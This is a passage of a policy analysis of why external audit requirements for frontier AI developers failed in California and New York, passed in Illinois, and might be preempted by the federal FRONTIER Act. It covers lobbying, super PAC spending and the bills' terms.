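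Bores later blamed the industry's money, and Miller and colleagues described him as buried by it. But the pro-regulation network spent nearly twice as much as the industry on the race, so the result is poor evidence that the larger budget wins. Other legislators may still have learned that sponsoring an AI law can attract millions of dollars of hostile advertising. The attack also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI employees objected so strongly.

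The other results were mixed:

- Scott Wiener, who wrote the Californian bill that lost its audit requirement, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. So did Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law.
- Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate, lost in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state. Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee had spent $4.8 million on her campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.
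- Byron Donalds won the governorship of Florida after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. He then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, with two races still uncalled, and for 10 of the 17 Public First backed. These success rates of 85 and 59 per cent are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

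Two thirds of voters told an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, but the campaigns in these races focused on data centres, jobs and inequality, not audits. The super PACs mainly disagreed over whether Congress should override state AI laws. An override could remove Illinois's audit requirement, so donors can affect audits without mentioning them. The industry also has an advantage in Congress because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

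### The case against the Illinois audits

The trade associations' letters are better evidence of their views on audits than the spending totals. CTA (2026) wrote to the Senate sponsor of Illinois SB 315 on 22 May. NetChoice's vice-president Amy Bos testified against the bill on 26 May and asked the governor to veto it on 2 June (Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). CCIA also asked for a veto on 5 June (CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026)).

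All three complained that there were too few qualified auditors. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that the audits don't begin until 2028 and that the law will create demand for auditors. The law also sets a fairly low bar, since auditors need "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Some firms will probably qualify in time. It is less certain that they will be good and independent, because developers employ most of the researchers who could do the work.

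The associations also said that auditors had no standards to apply. Auditors in Illinois don't need a general measure of AI safety, because they compare a developer's conduct with its own published framework, as the law firm Akerman explains. But they do need standards for their own work, such as how many records to sample and when to refuse a clean report. The law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and Bos was right that none exist for the safety of frontier models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency could publish guidance, though it would not be binding.

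Some frameworks also commit developers to too little for an auditor to check. The centre quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer can hardly break.

In her testimony, though not in her veto request, Bos argued that the bill's terms were too vague. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, but did not say whether a chance of 0.1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent, was reasonable. She predicted that audits would become "theater". An auditor who only compares a developer's conduct with a framework can mostly avoid such questions. Her objection is stronger for the parts of an audit that cover the law's general duties, though courts already decide what counts as reasonable care in many other fields.

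She kept the claim that the law would punish companies for failing to do the impossible, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which would face those penalties, supported the bill, so they presumably thought they could comply. The maximum penalty for one violation is also only 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. CTA made a better point in complaining that the bill lacked a clear safe harbour, a rule protecting companies that meet set conditions. Legislators could answer that objection and keep the audit by protecting a developer that hires a competent auditor in good faith, even if officials later dislike the auditor's methods.

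An auditor who sees model weights or security plans could leak trade secrets, though none of the three associations raised this in their letters. Legislators still added procedures for protecting proprietary information through amendments. The Daily Herald reported that the amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, a campaign group called Secure AI, and Anthropic. The procedures are untested, so leaks remain a risk.

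Bos warned that the cost would drive developers out of Illinois and fall hardest on start-ups, but she did not estimate it. The revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the audit, and the best-known frontier developers already have their headquarters elsewhere. CTA also warned the senator that the bill would probably lower Illinois's place in the association's own ranking of innovation-friendly states.

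The associations' main alternative was to wait. CTA wanted to see first how the laws in California and New York worked, but those laws do not require audits, so they would provide little evidence about them. CCIA and NetChoice proposed a study. CCIA pointed to Virginia, which had told a state department to examine whether it could license independent organisations to verify AI systems and whether objective measures of risk existed. Studying these questions could improve an audit rule, but the associations suggested no deadline and did not promise to support audits if the answers were favourable. Without such commitments, a study can produce a report but no rule, as happened with Al Franken's credit-rating board.

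### Who gives regulators evidence?

The letters offered little evidence for their central claim. CTA and NetChoice cited no source for the shortage of auditors they claimed, and CCIA's only outside references were to the Virginia and Connecticut laws. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in comments to federal agencies.

The researchers wanted to know whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, the tactic Wendy Wagner called information capture. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests about AI, then excluded mass campaigns, duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages, among others, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against 101 documents they had marked up by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment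 length and for differences between organisations and between requests.

Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

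Companies did not cite their own work unusually often either. Just 38 organisations, of several types, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. But when companies did cite their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities. The researchers treat this as a lead for further study.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. The companies may still have had undue influence. A count of citations can't show which comments changed a rule, and a company can give officials data in a comment or a meeting without citing anything. The study also covered only requests that had led to a government response, so it missed any that an agency had dropped.

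Earlier interviews pointed to less visible kinds of influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss), and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none. These were the opinions of a small group, not measurements of influence, and they predate the super PACs and the first state laws on frontier models.

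### Do large developers want audits to hold back their rivals?

Critics also accuse the largest developers of wanting regulation for selfish reasons. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and that independent experts should audit them. A few weeks later, Marc Andreessen, who had his own stake in the argument as an investor in start-ups, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that some AI executives were like the bootleggers who profited when religious campaigners got alcohol banned. He thought they wanted the government to protect a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and developers who give their models away.

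The charge is more plausible for licences than for audits, because licences can keep newcomers out of a market, as they do in medicine. Illinois requires audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up can build and sell a frontier model before it needs an audit. While its revenue stays below that threshold, the rule burdens only its larger rivals.

A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest companies above the threshold and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Neither share is likely to put a company out of business. The rivals with most to lose may be other large developers. A developer that already keeps good records and invites outside testers would have less to change than one that does neither, and it might gain customers if the less prepared company received a bad report. Companies below the threshold could also come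 under pressure if large customers began to insist on audits or legislators lowered the threshold.

Large developers may also hope for less liability. In 2026, OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was very weak and unlikely to pass. SB 315 does not let a company offer a clean audit in place of compensation to victims, though a company that supports both bills might hope for that exchange. The law creates no new right for private citizens to sue, but it also doesn't protect companies from claims under existing law, and CTA objected to it because it lacked a safe harbour. A clean audit might still help a company in court as evidence of reasonable care.

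Another motive for supporting audit rules is to get one manageable rule instead of many. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress can later adopt. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents this as a route to a national standard. Politico described it as a campaign for state laws acceptable to the industry, after the industry's preferred federal legislation had stalled. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a plan in June for a federal framework that would build on the state laws, including Illinois's. OpenAI could reasonably accept a modest audit in Illinois to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

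Yew and Judge (2025) make a related criticism in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, which Tran and colleagues summarise as arguing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. An audit against a developer's own framework is open to this criticism because the company writes most of the standards used in an audit the state requires. On this account, a developer could support audits to keep the state from setting stricter standards itself, whether or not the audits hurt any rival.

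A company's public endorsement of audit rules doesn't show whether it is acting on these motives or on concern about safety, since it would say much the same thing either way. The provisions it supports are better evidence when the motives would lead to different choices. A developer worried mainly about safety should support deep access for auditors and outside standards for frameworks, even though it would bear much of the burden itself. One that wanted to hold back rivals would be more likely to seek a low threshold or expensive requirements that it already met. One that wanted to escape liability would make its support depend on legal protection.

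OpenAI and Anthropic supported a law that exempts small competitors and gives the two companies no immunity, which counts against the simplest versions of the regulatory capture charge. Forkast (2026) reported that in September OpenAI also endorsed Californian bills on independent risk assessments and standards for AI auditors. Forkast linked the endorsement to the attack on Hugging Face that July, but OpenAI had supported the Illinois audits before the attack.

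The more informative documents are mostly private. Anthropic's requested amendments to SB 315 would show whether it asked for stronger auditors, narrower audits or both. A company's messages to legislators and trade associations could show whether its private and public positions match. Its conduct from 2028 will also be evidence of its motives, because a developer that wants audits for safety has little reason to choose a lenient auditor or make its framework vaguer.

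## Why did audit rules fall in California and New York but pass in Illinois?

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois included external audit requirements in bills on frontier AI, but only Illinois enacted them. California's governor vetoed the first bill with these requirements, and the state's legislators cut them from the next bill. New York's legislators cut them before either house had voted.

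The table compares the bills at a point when each contained an audit.

| | SB 1047, California (2024) | SB 53, California (July 2025 text) | RAISE Act, New York (March 2025 text) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor would check | Compliance with the bill, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk | Compliance with the developer's own safety protocol | Compliance with the bill, which contained a similar ban | Compliance with the Act, including the duty to follow the developer's own framework |
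| What the public would see | Redacted records | Aggregated information drawn from audit summaries | A redacted report | A redacted report with a summary |
| Maximum penalties for developers | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million for the gravest first violation, then $10 million | 5% of the developer's total computing cost for frontier models, then 15% | $1 million, then $3 million |
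| What happened to the audit | The governor vetoed the bill | Legislators removed it by 5 September 2025 | Legislators removed it by 9 June 2025 | It became law, with audits from 2028 |

Illinois's penalties are much lower than those in New York's original bill. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for its frontier models could have faced a $50 million fine for a first violation of the New York bill. In Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million.

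### California's veto and deletion

California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take safety precautions before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted his reasons. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing. None of these reasons concerns audits, so the veto does not show that he opposed them.

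Newsom then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended independent assessment of developers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, initially had no audit clause. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed one, and Wiener agreed. The committee argued that developers should not assess themselves without outside checks, just as students don't grade their own exams.

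Under the clause, an auditor would have checked each year whether a developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and reported any parts too unclear to check. The attorney general would have received a short summary, exempt from the state's public records law. The audits would have begun in 2030, because the committee accepted that there were too few qualified auditors. It also thought a definite future requirement would encourage more firms to enter the business.

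The committee cited New York's RAISE Act in support, describing audits as arguably the most significant difference between that act and SB 53. New York's legislature had passed the act the month before, but the version it passed no longer required audits.

By 5 September, legislators had removed the audit clause from California's bill too. They had also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside auditors.

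The committee attributed the changes to "opposition concerns" but did not say who had asked for the audits to be removed. City & State New York (2025) attributes the bill's changes to wealthy and powerful AI developers. But the committee's list of registered opponents consists mainly of business groups and trade associations and includes no frontier developer. Anthropic is listed as a supporter. Other developers may have worked through their trade associations, as some appear to have done in Illinois.

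After the audits were removed, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for his amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They now objected to the remaining penalties and to quarterly reports on the risks of models that developers use internally. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed SB 53 without the audits soon afterwards.

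### When New York's audits disappeared

The texts of New York's RAISE Act show that two published accounts are wrong about when the bill lost its audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that the state initially passed the requirement, which then disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* also lists audits among the requirements of the bill that the legislature sent to Governor Kathy Hochul.

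| Date | What happened | Audit clause? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the bill | Yes |
| 16 May 2025 | The Assembly printed version A | Probably |
| 9 June 2025 | Both houses printed version B | No |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses passed version B | No |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signed it | No |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the text | No |

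The original New York bill, published by the New York State Legislature, required a yearly audit. Version B, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), doesn't mention one. The version dates in Plural Policy and PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, which track bills, show that legislators removed the clause at the committee stage, before either house voted and six months before Hochul signed the bill.

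New York legislators probably removed the audit requirement in version B itself. Digital Policy Alert's entry for version A, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, describes yearly audits, although its summary may come from the original bill. California's committee also linked to version A when it wrote that the RAISE Act required audits, so its mistake may have been to rely on that version. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, correctly reported in June 2025 that the requirement had been removed.

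The correct date undermines the common explanation that developers persuaded Hochul to remove the clause. They may have pressed her hard in the autumn, but legislators had already deleted it. Industry groups could have lobbied the legislators in the spring instead, but the printed bills record only the changes, not the reasons for them. Version B also dropped the bill's whistleblower protections. Bores's office explained that existing labour law already covered most of that conduct, so not every deletion was necessarily a concession to industry.

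The original clause would have required developers already covered by the bill to have an auditor as soon as it took effect, 90 days after becoming law. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer was complying with all its main duties, including a duty to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The auditor would therefore have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

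### How the governor rewrote the bill

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it, through what are called chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains how this works:

1. The governor tells legislative leaders which changes she wants in return for her signature.
2. If they agree, she signs the original bill.
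3. The leaders introduce a second bill containing the changes, which the legislature then passes.

No formal rule compels the legislature to pass the second bill, but MultiState reports that no legislature has dared to break such a deal. Hochul has demanded changes to roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors. The procedure gives her more influence than a veto alone because she can also propose new text.

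Governor Kathy Hochul opened talks on the RAISE Act by proposing to replace it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York. An unnamed source told Axios that her draft dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, as well as the requirements for detailed safety standards and reports of security incidents (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Even if the audit clause had survived until then, this draft would have left the auditor with much less to check.

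Legislators won some of it back. The final law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to monitor AI (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). But the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The second bill, signed in March 2026 according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it.

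Hochul could have asked for audits during these negotiations, and legislators could have tried to restore them. She is therefore responsible for the law's lack of audits, but not for their original deletion.

### Illinois passes an audit rule in eight weeks

In Illinois, SB 315 began in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", apparently as a placeholder. A Senate committee approved it that March, but it stalled from April 2025 until May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed four amendments between 11 and 21 May 2026. On 21 May the Senate adopted all four and passed the bill by 52 votes to 5.

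The House moved almost as quickly. On 25 May it voted 66 to 29 to suspend one of its procedural rules. A committee approved the bill 12 to 0 on 26 May, and the full House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had already included audits in a separate proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, so the idea was not new to Illinois legislators in May, though the text of SB 315 was.

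Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. It applies the audit requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, set out the main terms:

- **Start:** a developer must retain an independent auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.
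- **Scope:** each year the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, and assesses its internal controls for doing so.
- **Report:** the auditor explains each departure from the rules and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.
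- **Penalties:** the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit is itself a violation.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins in 2028. Most other provisions begin a year earlier. Opponents therefore have until the end of 2027 to seek a repeal or a further delay before the first audits are due.

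Earlier in 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, the bill to limit developers' liability, which Anthropic opposed. OpenAI later endorsed SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that "a key voice in the debate had a sudden change of heart", apparently meaning OpenAI.

OpenAI may have wanted both limited liability and a common set of state rules, in which case its position did not change. Or it may have turned to SB 315 because SB 3444 was attracting criticism and had little chance of passing. The order of events fits either explanation.

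### What an Illinois auditor will not check

The Act lists subjects that a developer's framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects model weights from theft. But, as in any compliance audit, the developer decides how strict its promises are.

Auditing developers against their own frameworks could make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that gives novices significant help with biological weapons, and another promises only to consider extra safeguards. Both then release similar models that give this help. The first has broken its framework and receives a critical report. The second considers extra safeguards, decides they are unnecessary, and passes.

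A developer that expects to miss a commitment in its framework could also weaken the commitment first, and the audit would then compare its later conduct with the weaker version. The developer has to publish any important change with a justification within 30 days, so critics would at least be able to see the change and ask about it. They could not do that if the company had simply ignored an internal policy.

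The deleted Californian clause would have addressed part of this problem by requiring auditors to report promises too unclear to check. Levi and colleagues do not list such a duty in their account of the Illinois Act. The Illinois audit is otherwise somewhat broader than the Californian one, because it also covers legal duties such as reporting incidents on time. An auditor could therefore catch a developer that had hidden a serious incident, even if its framework was vague.

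The Act does not require audits of companies with revenue below $500 million, even if their models are as capable as a larger rival's. In 2024, Newsom raised a similar concern about smaller models. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so the consequences of a critical report depend on whether that office has the staff and the will to bring a case.

### A White House letter to Utah

Utah's HB 286, a transparency bill for AI developers, died in 2026 after the White House sent a letter opposing it. The decisive opponent appears to have been the federal government rather than a company. The order of events suggests the letter mattered, though bills also die for lack of time or support.

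Republicans control Utah's legislature and had reason to avoid a public dispute with a Republican president. The letter alone is not evidence of regulatory capture. A critic would also have to show that the industry sought the White House's intervention and that the bill's failure harmed the public.

Party loyalty does not fully explain why Illinois acted differently. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Yet nobody in the Illinois House voted against the bill, and several Republicans sponsored it. After it passed into law, the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) publicised the law's audits and other safeguards.

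### Which explanations fit the cases?

The votes, dates, texts and the Californian committee's reason for removing the audits are all documented. Outside commentators assert that industry pressure removed New York's audits, but they put the removal at the wrong stage. Any explanation of why Illinois reached a different result is an inference.

In Illinois, two of the companies that would have to pay for audits supported a bill that required them, so legislators could doubt the trade associations' claim that the requirement was unworkable. This split among developers is probably the most useful explanation for the different outcomes, but a split alone was not enough in California. Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025 while the associations opposed it, but by then the bill no longer required audits. Anthropic's letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced,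 praised the bill's disclosure requirements and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It did not ask legislators to restore the audits. Illinois differed because large developers publicly accepted the audit requirement itself.

The companies may also have supported the bill partly because it was advancing. A developer that expects a bill to pass has good reason to endorse it and try to influence the details. The sequence of amendments cannot show whether legislators would have dropped the audits if OpenAI had objected.

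A modest scope may make an audit rule easier to pass, but it doesn't guarantee success. The two broadest versions, in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, failed, and Illinois passed a narrower one. But California's July 2025 clause also failed, though it was narrower than Illinois's and would have let the public see less of the results.

Illinois gave developers about 18 months between signature and the first audit duty. California offered more than four years, but its audit clause was still dropped. The distant start date may even have made the audits easier to give up, because supporters lost nothing immediately and could hope to restore them before 2030. A longer delay therefore does not necessarily help an audit rule pass.

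Public attention to the attack on Hugging Face can't explain the Illinois vote, because the attack took place days after Pritzker signed the Act. There had also been no long public campaign over the bill, since only 16 days passed between its first amendment and the final House vote. MultiState writes that AI safety advocates had seemed ready to spend the year implementing California's law instead of fighting new political battles.

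The bill's speed may have helped it pass in Illinois. Opponents had little time to organise, and the Consumer Technology Association's letter to the bill's sponsor arrived the day after the Senate passed it. This fits poorly with Culpepper's finding that business does best when the public pays little attention. But he studied organised managers, and in Illinois the developers and their associations were on opposite sides.

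Presidential ambition does not predict whether a governor will sign an AI safety bill. WIRED describes Pritzker as a potential presidential candidate. *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (WTTW News, 2026) reports that he complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. An ambitious Democrat might welcome that contrast with the Trump administration. But many people also saw Newsom as a likely presidential candidate, and he vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another.

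The governors may have influenced the bills indirectly, because legislators expected them to object to audits. California legislators who remembered Newsom's veto of SB 1047 could have removed audits from SB 53 to make another veto less likely. New York's legislators could similarly have expected objections from Hochul. By the time SB 315 reached Pritzker in Illinois, however, he had said he would sign it. There is no direct evidence that legislators in California or New York dropped the audits for this reason, but it would explain why neither governor had to remove them.

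Illinois also had the advantage of acting third, after California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. Developers were already preparing to publish frameworks and report incidents in those states, so the audit was the main addition. In California and New York, opponents were still disputing who the law should cover and how large the fines should be, and audits were one of many provisions a sponsor could trade away.

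A common model also suited OpenAI, which wanted uniform state rules. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The Act also bars local governments in Illinois from regulating AI, so developers do not face separate local rules there.

Four states are too few to show which of these causes mattered most. The cases are also not independent, because each legislature could learn from earlier ones and officials copied one another's texts. In Illinois, several conditions changed at once: large developers endorsed the audit, two similar laws already existed and the bill moved unusually fast.

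New York may provide a better comparison. On 15 May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, introduced a bill to add outside verification to the state's law. The bill was in committee in July (Smith Moses, 2026). If the same legislature and governor accept this requirement, which the 2025 law lacked, developers' endorsements and the Illinois precedent will look more important than anything specific to Illinois.

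## What have Washington and Brussels done about AI audits?

Congress could override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit is due in 2028. A valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, so Congress can preempt state rules with or without replacing them. The leading federal bill on frontier AI would require audits nationwide and stop states from requiring their own.

How much the states would lose depends on whether the federal law sets a ceiling, which bars them from requiring more than it does, or a floor, which lets them require more but not less. For example, if the federal law required only a compliance audit, a floor would let a state also require auditors to judge whether a developer's framework is strict enough. A ceiling would prevent this, and would also prevent states from stepping in if federal officials neglected the audits.

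### Attempts to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily let a federal institute review their models should get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

A few months later Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that offered no federal rules in return. Its supporters had put it into a large budget bill, where fewer people might notice it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opposition was probably weaker than the vote suggests, since senators who expected the moratorium to fail had little reason to defend it.

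President Trump then acted without Congress to pressure the states. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

An executive order can't repeal a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued. But the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant can change what legislators are willing to pass, much as the threat of a budget rider helped push Arthur Levitt into a compromise. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency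 Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In it, the FTC argued that a state law like Colorado's is preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, even if Congress never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Courts would ultimately decide, and the FTC's theory looks weak against audit requirements because Congress has passed no general law on frontier models that they could conflict with.

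In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt to combine preemption with audits. Their draft Great American AI Act ran to 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have required audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue and barred certain state AI laws for three years.

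Opposition came from both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His group had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. State legislators also objected, and 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter on 16 June against the three-year freeze (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

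The sponsors spent seven weeks rewriting the draft and introduced the result on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It now preempted state laws only on catastrophic risks. That satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft and now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The defenders of state laws had themselves used dilution, to weaken a clause that would have overridden those laws. But the narrower clause has no end date, while the original freeze would have expired after three years.

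### Whom the FRONTIER Act would audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Developers in higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
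| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A compliance audit every year |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

These thresholds would cover some companies that Illinois leaves out. A start-up with average revenue of $17 million a year could need a federal audit if it had raised and spent $1 billion. However, a developer with yearly revenue of $600 million that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

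The bill's yearly audit resembles Illinois's, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. This improves on Illinois's model because a developer couldn't pass just by promising very little. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that went a year without a required audit could owe $365 million, compared with Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

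The largest developers would also need a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would assess whether the framework and the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold unfavourable findings. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

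The standard for adequacy requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $1 billion in benefits, and the only danger is a disaster costing $100 billion. If the verifier puts the chance of that disaster at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. At 1 in 50, the expected loss is $2 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions. The standard also compares total benefits with total risks, regardless of whether the people who benefit are the ones at risk.

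Officials who disliked these checks could weaken them without repealing anything. Very large developers must hire a verifier starting one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity for the work, but the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. The Under Secretary may also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them.

In September OpenAI endorsed the requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is consistent with its support for the Illinois audits, and it left OpenAI free to bargain over the other provisions, including preemption.

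### What Section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) would forbid states to adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, decide what their agencies buy and apply laws that don't single out AI developers.

The word "new" makes it arguable whether existing laws are affected. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets, which removes most of the doubt about the sponsors' aim. A court might still give more weight to the text than to the summary.

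The bill would create a gap because preemption would begin as soon as it became law, while developers would have up to a year to arrange a federal audit. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, federal audits might not start until July 2028. Illinois's audits would have started in January 2028, but the state could no longer enforce them. California's existing disclosure rules could also lapse months before their federal replacements were ready. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes AI audits, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*.

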